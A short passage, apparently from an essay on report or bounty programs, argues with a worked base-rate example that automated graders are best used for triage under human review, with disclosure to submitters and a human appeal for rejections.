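Automated graders are better suited to triage, where a person can still correct them. Suppose a program receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid, and its grader passes 90% of the valid reports and 10% of the invalid ones. The grader would pass 45 valid reports and 95 invalid ones. If its decisions were final, about two-thirds of the payments would go to invalid reports. If staff reviewed those 140 reports instead, they would avoid those payments and read 86% fewer reports than if they reviewed all 1,000.

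The grader would also have rejected five valid reports. Checking a random 100 of its 860 rejections would find fewer than one of those five on average, so spot checks alone aren't enough. Submitters are the most likely to notice a wrong rejection. A program that uses automated triage should therefore tell them that software made the decision and give every submitter, including newcomers with no reputation score, one appeal to a person.
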